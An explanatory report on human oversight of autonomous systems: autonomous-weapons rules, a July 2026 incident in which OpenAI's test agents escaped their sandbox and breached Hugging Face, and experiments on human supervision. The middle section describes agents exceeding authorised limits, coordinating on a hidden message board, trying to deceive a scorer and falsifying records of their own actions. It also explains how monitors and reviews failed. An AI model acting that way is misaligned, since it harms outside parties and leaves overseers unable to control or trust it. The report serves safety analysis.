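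The directive does not ban such weapons, but its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding.

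The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, did not settle that either. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

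Supporters of binding rules argue that nobody can reliably predict or limit what these weapons will do, and that it is unclear who is responsible when they kill the wrong people. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get them. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews.

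The main counterargument is that international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The United States has also argued in earlier meetings that autonomy can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. That may be true of software that holds a target a pilot has marked, but the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone chose its own aim point, does little to support the claim.

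Any rule that allows one arrangement and bans the other would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could not tell the two kinds of drone apart without reading their software, which they would probably recover only from wreckage. In this case the software was readable because nobody had encrypted the module. The main international export regimes do not cover the software. Nvidia says it does not sell Jetson modules in Russia but cannot track them after sale.

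### Whether a rule on human judgement would have covered this strike

A rule worded like the American directive might not have prohibited the attack. American officials have said that human judgement does not require a person to choose each target, and that it includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The Russian operators made such decisions when they sent a drone to a particular petrol station. Some of the directive's other requirements would have been harder to meet. Commanders must be able to expect a weapon to work as intended in realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot carry out its operator's intentions must break off the attack or request further instructions, and a drone without a link can only do the first.

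A stricter rule requiring a person to choose each individual target would have prohibited the arrangement that investigators describe. It would not have protected the petrol station, because a pilot could have marked the same propane tanks on a screen without breaking the rule.

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on the rest. The ban on targeting people would not apply to a drone that was looking for propane tanks, even though it killed three people, but the limits would. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross suggested restricting such weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and requiring human supervision with a chance to intervene. The strike met none of these conditions, because a petrol station is not military by nature, this one was in a city, and the drone had no antenna through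 which a person could supervise it or intervene.

Existing law applied to the most important decision, which people made before the launch. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attackers must weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. If this station had no such use, the attack was illegal regardless of whether a person or the drone picked the aim point.

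Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that the strike shows a failure to obey existing law, which another law would not fix. This argument is strong for deliberate attacks on civilian targets, but weaker for an army that wants to obey the law and needs to know how large an area a drone may search, for how long, and what chance operators must have to call it back. Existing law sets no figures for these limits, but a new treaty could. Russia might still refuse to sign it, or sign it and ignore it.

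## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a task and confined them to a closed test environment. Unlike the operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia, OpenAI's staff could still stop their agents, but they did not connect the attack with them until 20 July.

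Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment for their six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on the seven questions they would answer. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Its safeguards and response were outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence on those comes mostly from OpenAI.

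### The task and its limits

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI uses the exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

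OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, and many ran for days. About 95% of those that took part in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. People set the goal and the limits, and security tools would raise an alarm if something looked wrong, but nobody approved individual actions.

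Some of the exercises were probably impossible. The set included 198 exercises (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). A persistent agent with an impossible task has a lot of time to look for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the research model for similar behaviour, which made the model more likely to repeat it.

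Removing the unsolved exercises would have been an easy precaution, but some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, and solving those would show that a model is more capable. OpenAI could have kept the unsolved exercises and given each agent less time.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

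A week later, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage of that service. Responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

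The alarm of 27 June met the first of the five conditions for a useful intervention because people saw the problem, but they misjudged it. An alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because the test is meant to produce some of the behavior that sets it off. The messages were a clearer sign, since the agents were not supposed to be able to reach one another. OpenAI would have lost some computing time and faced a delay if it had stopped the run, and the staff still had two weeks before anyone outside was harmed.

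### From the break-in to the discovery

The times below are in UTC and come from the two August reports, except for Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the internet again, and later that day they set up new message boards |
| 11 July, 04.38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data |
| 11 July, 16.07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
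| 12 July, about 01.30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12.03 | An alarm at OpenAI reports unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17.37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |
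| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

Hugging Face's staff ended the attack about two and a half days after the agents first took data from a server. The attack had already shrunk by then because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended those runs. If so, an external stop slowed the attack most, though there is no sign that anyone ended the runs for that purpose.

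OpenAI took nine days from the first loss of data to connect its own agents to the attack. On 17 July, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. They discovered the link through a separate incident on 19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Staff first tried to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm was raised over that incident, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same credentials.

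Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

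### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

About 1,200 agents found the main message board, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. About 6% of the agents used the board if OpenAI launched 20,000, or about 2.4% if it launched 50,000.

Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model and were reading the same messages, unlike the thousands of soldiers in Scharre's argument, who would rarely all make the same mistake. One agent refused, writing that the activity was malicious, but this had no effect on the others.

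The agents had approval procedures that resembled human oversight, but no human was on the board. They posted plans for other agents to veto and marked shared resources "HOLD" to prevent interference. In one case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none arrived.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence of motive is the reasoning text that these models write before they act. This text may be incomplete, but it is better evidence than the explanation Summer Yue got from her email agent, because the agent wrote that explanation after it had acted.

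Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents knew how to produce the correct answers. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. In July, the common explanation had been that the agents wanted to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report still describes their aim as finding the solutions online.

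The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

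The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed. An operator predicting their behaviour from the real scoring rules would have seen no reason for them to attack another company.

The agents' reasoning also shows that they knew the limits they had been given. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Unlike Yue's email agent, which had probably lost its rule, many of these agents acted against a rule they still had.

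### How much a person would have to read

Wijk and colleagues collected about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent wrote and did. Many ran to several million tokens. Suppose, to be generous to the reader, that the average was only one million, which is about 750,000 words. At an assumed pace of 250 words a minute:

- One transcript: 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours
- All 1,300 transcripts: 65,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work

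The investigators would have needed about 1,350 readers to finish the transcripts in six eight-hour days. These transcripts came only from agents already known to have used the board. Anyone looking for problems in advance would have had to choose which transcripts to read from tens of thousands.

The message board was much shorter. It held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, and at 10 seconds each, a person could read them in 175 hours. Messages arrived at an average of about 520 an hour, but one person could read only 360, and so would have fallen further behind every hour, as Waymo's helpers did in the blackout. Two people reading at all times, in shifts, could have kept up on average. In the first three hours, the agents posted 1,188 messages, which one person could have read in about three hours and twenty minutes.

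Most messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding work, and there were so many to read that investigators struggled to establish what the agents had done. But the first message was reason enough to stop, because agents that are meant to be isolated should not be sending messages. Responders already knew that the agents were communicating during the run of 27 June, so the amount of reading does not explain why that run continued.

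### Using AI to read what AI has done

Hugging Face's staff and Wijk and colleagues both relied on AI to do most of the reading. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need about 147 hours to read them. Hugging Face said its AI agents finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

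Wijk and colleagues were less satisfied with their AI assistants. The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the message board.

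The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Another company's model might not share its blind spots, though it could have others.

The records were not fully reliable either. Investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This and the investigators' finding may refer to different runs or logs. If they refer to the same ones, the investigators' count is more persuasive because they found specific altered records.

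### What longer runs do to review

Suppose 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and one person has a single eight-hour day to review the run afterwards. At 30 seconds per action, the reviewer gets through 960. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Length of the run | Actions taken | Share the person can review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,000 | 16% |
| 8 hours | 48,000 | 2% |
| 24 hours | 144,000 | 0.7% |
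| 72 hours | 432,000 | 0.2% |

If the reviewer instead works eight hours every day while the agents run, the share of actions reviewed in the three-day run stays at about 0.7%. The agents still take 96,000 actions in each 16-hour overnight gap. The attack on Hugging Face took place largely over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the recovered actions fell on Saturday 11 July alone. A person reading for eight hours at the same pace would have covered an eighth of them.

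Longer runs also seem to need more review, because OpenAI found that agents given more time were more likely to test the limits of their environment and end up on the message board. But people can check a smaller share of the actions in a longer run. Shorter runs would help with both problems, but some useful work takes days, and OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do with plenty of time. A compromise is to pause each run at intervals and let it continue only after a check for forbidden connections and credentials, which does not require anyone to read the whole transcript.

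### How long other breaches went unnoticed

Nine days is short compared with some other cases. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, but people didn't learn of it until August, at least a month and possibly nearly three months later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests, the earliest of which had taken place in April, three to four months before. Anthropic may have found out some time before it published, so discovery may have taken less time than that.

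In all three cases, the delay was far longer than the agents needed to do their work. In the Hugging Face case, agents went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A review a week later can help the victim change passwords and can prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to prevent the first breach. OpenAI might also have learned of its agents' role later if Hugging Face had not detected the attack and gone public. A victim with less capable security staff might not have noticed the attack.

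Incidents like these are little help in estimating how often agents exceed their limits, because the number of uneventful runs is rarely published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did publish full counts for one set of its own cyber tests. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. The rate for ordinary office work may be very different, since agents in hacking tests are told to look for ways into systems.

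The unsanctioned actions also came in clusters. The 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, whereas if they had been spread at random they would have occurred in about 18. Ending each run at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented the other nine actions. Reading a small sample of runs is a less dependable safeguard, because a person who picked 12 of the 122 at random would miss all ten runs with unsanctioned actions about a third of the time.

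### Whether it matters that these were tests

OpenAI emphasises that its customers do not get the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In a summary published with its report, OpenAI describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". The main model was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

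This is a good reason not to apply the numbers from July to ordinary use. The July test ran a persistent hacking model on an impossible task with its filters off, which is very different from asking a commercial agent to tidy a spreadsheet. However, OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale, since it would still leave seven of 700 attackers. Seven agents might have achieved much less, because the 700 relied heavily on one another's discoveries, but a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

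The argument is weaker as a defence of the tests themselves. Hugging Face's servers were real, and its staff had not agreed to take part. Developers have a sound reason to remove safeguards in such tests, since they would otherwise measure the filters and not the model. But the closed environment then has to provide all the protection the safeguards would have given, against models whose abilities nobody has measured yet. Misconfiguration, as in Anthropic's tests, is no better an excuse, because setup mistakes are among the things a second barrier is meant to catch.

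A fairer comparison is with a leak from a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Such a leak would not be evidence that ordinary medicines are infectious, but the laboratory would still be at fault, even if it kept the virus only for research.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI began its response on 20 July by blocking all runs of ExploitGym and removing from the test environment the service that the agents had used as a message board. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on models in the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running. It took them several days to list everything they needed to switch off, even with the whole company looking.

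OpenAI's longer-term changes address the decision that went wrong on 27 June. The company uses AI monitors to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and is extending them to all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff on call around the clock then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end a run automatically when nobody responds.

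A run used to continue unless somebody decided to stop it, but under the new practice it stops unless somebody can show that it is harmless. This fits Bainbridge's advice that a process should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and inexpensive. Halting a test harms nobody, and the test can start again the next day. Few of the other machines in these incidents could be stopped so safely. A robotaxi that halts, for example, may block an ambulance.

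OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if the notification and the decision had taken an hour, staff would have had plenty of time to intervene. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. It also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, although they did not act in June.

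False alarms could gradually weaken the new rule. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, a batch of 50,000 runs produces 50 false alarms, which take staff 25 hours to clear at half an hour each. Researchers waiting for results would press the staff to work faster. Requiring conclusive proof prevents rushed checks only as long as managers accept the lost time.

The monitors also depend on the agents' reasoning staying readable and honest. In July the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. Later models may disguise theirs. OpenAI has therefore also tightened the network limits and separated them into independent layers, which do not depend on what a model writes. It is developing a tool that will let responders halt all tests of a given type at once.

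Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Outside investigators still have no settled role. According to The Decoder, METR has argued for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and test whether a developer's fixes work, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI included neither the causes nor the fixes. They also admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, though they stood by their conclusions.

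## Experiments on how well people supervise automated systems

In experiments, researchers decide when the machine goes wrong and count how many people notice. This lets them measure how often supervisors succeed, which accident files cannot show. Most of these experiments took place on screens or in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether a person improves an AI's decisions. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 results, which the researchers put on a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

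| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means that the better partner working alone would beat the combination about 56% of the time, so the average loss is small. The last two rows matter more for supervision, because they show that people improved the results when they were better at the task than the AI and harmed them when they were worse.

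In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the person's contribution depends on choosing well when the two disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that tested the same kind of participants on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

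If each question has two possible answers and the person and the AI make their errors independently, they would disagree on 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. A person would have to pick the right side more often than that to improve on the AI, but the combined score of 69% implies that people picked the right side only about 60% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the combined score for the birds implies that people picked the right side in about 86% of disagreements. They would have been right in only 61% by always trusting themselves, so they must have recognised many of the cases where the AI was right.

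Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, but the type of task did. Combining the two lowered performance on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and raised it on creative tasks such as writing (g = +0.19), although the gain could be due to chance.

Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is a strict test, since nobody may know beforehand which is better. The results also varied enormously between experiments. An average score treats all mistakes alike, but a supervisor who makes many small decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster. But AI models have improved a great deal since June 2023, and if the pattern still holds, the person is now the weaker of the two in more tasks.

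### Noticing a rare problem

A supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention goes back to wartime research on radar operators. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. At twelve irregular times in each half-hour, it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Those who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches did not show this decline.

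The jumps were easy to see, so the watchers missed them through lapses of attention, not poor eyesight. The jumps were also far more frequent than most real emergencies. Someone who watches a reliable machine may wait weeks for the first sign of trouble, which an experiment of a few hours cannot reproduce. But Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do and no alarm. Rotating staff every half-hour is an easy remedy in a control room with several operators, but it doesn't help one person who has left an agent running at home.

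### Judging the machine's advice

Automation bias affects what operators do after they notice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The task resembled part of an air-defence crew's job. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft with some or all of its distinguishing features obscured, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

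Participants practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten real rounds. In most rounds, they saw a suggestion after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

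Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. This understates the suggestions' influence, because participants who already agreed had no reason to switch. If half of the suggestions were correct, then half contradicted the participant, and participants switched in roughly 46% of those disagreements. Switching was often reasonable. Participants had got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so advice from a well-tested source deserved some weight.

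Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it, which they measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for people with some background, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

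The three percentages make the rise and fall look more certain than they are. The highest score in the sample was more than four standard deviations above the average, so the 16% describes very few people. The raw averages peaked near the typical respondent, but the fitted curve peaks at nearly twice the average score. The switching rate also counts people who accepted good advice along with those who accepted bad advice, so it doesn't measure errors. An analysis of participants who had done poorly in practice provides better evidence that knowledge helps. The share of their switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

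The experiment provides limited evidence about military crews because its participants were members of the public with no training in the task. They also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crews saw the software's classification first. Automation bias could therefore be stronger at a real console than in this experiment. Asking operators for their own judgement first might reduce the bias, but it would take a few seconds that they may not have.

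The bias also extended to human advisers. People switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when told the source was well tested, but preferred the AI when told the source was still in training. The problem may partly be deference to any confident second opinion, which replacing an AI adviser with a person would not remove.

A machine that makes occasional visible mistakes can keep its users alert. *"Good Enough" Agents*, a doctoral dissertation (Rodriguez, 2023), tested systems that recommend options in two studies, with 526 and 529 people. Features that designers add to increase trust, such as explanations and control settings, could lead people to trust the system too much. Making the recommendations less reliable reduced this excess trust because people then used their own judgement. A further study of 119 people who made decisions together with a robot had similar results.

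Making a machine less reliable can keep its users alert, but they then have to catch far more errors. In a hypothetical case, a machine is right 99% of the time and its complacent user catches 5% of its errors, which leaves just under 1% of its outputs as uncorrected errors. If the machine were right only 95% of the time, its user would have to catch 81% of the errors to do as well. Planting harmless fake errors is a better way to keep users alert. Airport security companies do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

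### Deciding in time

The best measurements of how long people take to respond come from research on self-driving cars that sometimes need the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

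At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 81 m in 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time. Designers also have to allow for slower drivers, because a warning that allows only the average time will come too late for many of them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at motorway speed when nothing was wrong. They took from about 2 seconds to more than 25, though most would have been quicker in an emergency.

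Experiments usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first touch of the wheel or brake. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong, so the figures probably make drivers seem more ready to take over than they are. The drivers also sat in the car and could feel it move, which a remote operator cannot do.

Surprise affects the quality of a response as well as its speed. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots handled these well when they were presented as in training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots. The sample was small, but the pilots were experienced and had practised recently. The result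 supports varied, unannounced drills over rehearsing the same few emergencies, and gives reason for caution about reaction times measured in people who expect a test.

### Commanding over a slow link

People adapt to a delayed link by slowing down. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay*, had people move objects with a remote-controlled arm whose response they saw only after a delay. They learned to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making the next one. They could still do the work accurately, but it took much longer.

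A job that needs 20 such corrections takes 8 seconds longer over a link with a delay of 0.4 seconds, and a minute longer over one with a delay of 3 seconds. The extra time is tolerable for a robot arm, which stays where it is between movements. A car at 30 km/h keeps moving while its driver waits, so the driver has to steer by a picture of where the car used to be. When the car drifts to one side, the driver corrects it, sees no effect yet, corrects again, and overshoots. Drivers can learn to steer early if the delay is steady, but this is much harder when the delay keeps changing.

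Speed limits such as Tesla's 10 mph and Waymo's 2 mph bring the conditions of remote driving closer to those of the robot arm, because at walking pace an operator has time to stop and look.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave the standard way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. It uses the time a robot can run usefully without attention (its neglect time) and the time a person needs to deal with it (its interaction time):

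number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a robot runs for 10 minutes by itself and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can in theory look after 10.5 ÷ 0.5 = 21 robots. This assumes that the robots need attention at different times and that the person switches between them instantly. If the person needs another 15 seconds each time to work out what is going on, the number falls to 14.

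The formula also doesn't measure how good the decisions are. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested decision quality with 42 US Navy personnel. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets while dealing with other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness were clearly worse. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that decisions deteriorate once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

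By that rule, the person in the first example should have about 15 robots, not 21. The spare 30% looks like waste on an ordinary day, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to fill it. Mackworth's watchers showed that too little work is also bad, so the safest load is somewhere in between. The Navy result comes from one task and one display, so the safe number for another system could be much higher or lower.

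### How often people catch a dangerous command

The largest test of people supervising an AI agent comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains why the company replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones.

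Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

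Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could veto a command, 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The small gain fits the meta-analysis, in which people add little to an AI that is better at the task than they are.

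The number of prompts a tester has already answered seems to matter a great deal. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fifty prompts can take much less time than Mackworth's half-hour, so repetition may wear people down faster than time does.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to all users. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no files of their own to lose, and somebody who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. Anthropic's description of the experiment also omits how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, but that figure does not show how many of the refusals were justified. Anthropic also had a commercial reason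 to prefer the automatic check, because its agent gets more done when it does not have to wait for people. Still, careless testers alone would not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 14% and 89%.

Anthropic's comparison of real use provides weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

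### Approving less and interrupting more

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate does not prove that people approve without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. People can form an opinion about a plan, and they see it once, before work begins, whereas a list of 80 shell commands arrives in pieces while they are trying to do something else. People also want different things from a plan, so many rejections have nothing to do with safety. Even so, the contrast suggests that people supervise better when they get a few decisions that matter.

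Many users had already let the agent act without asking for their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

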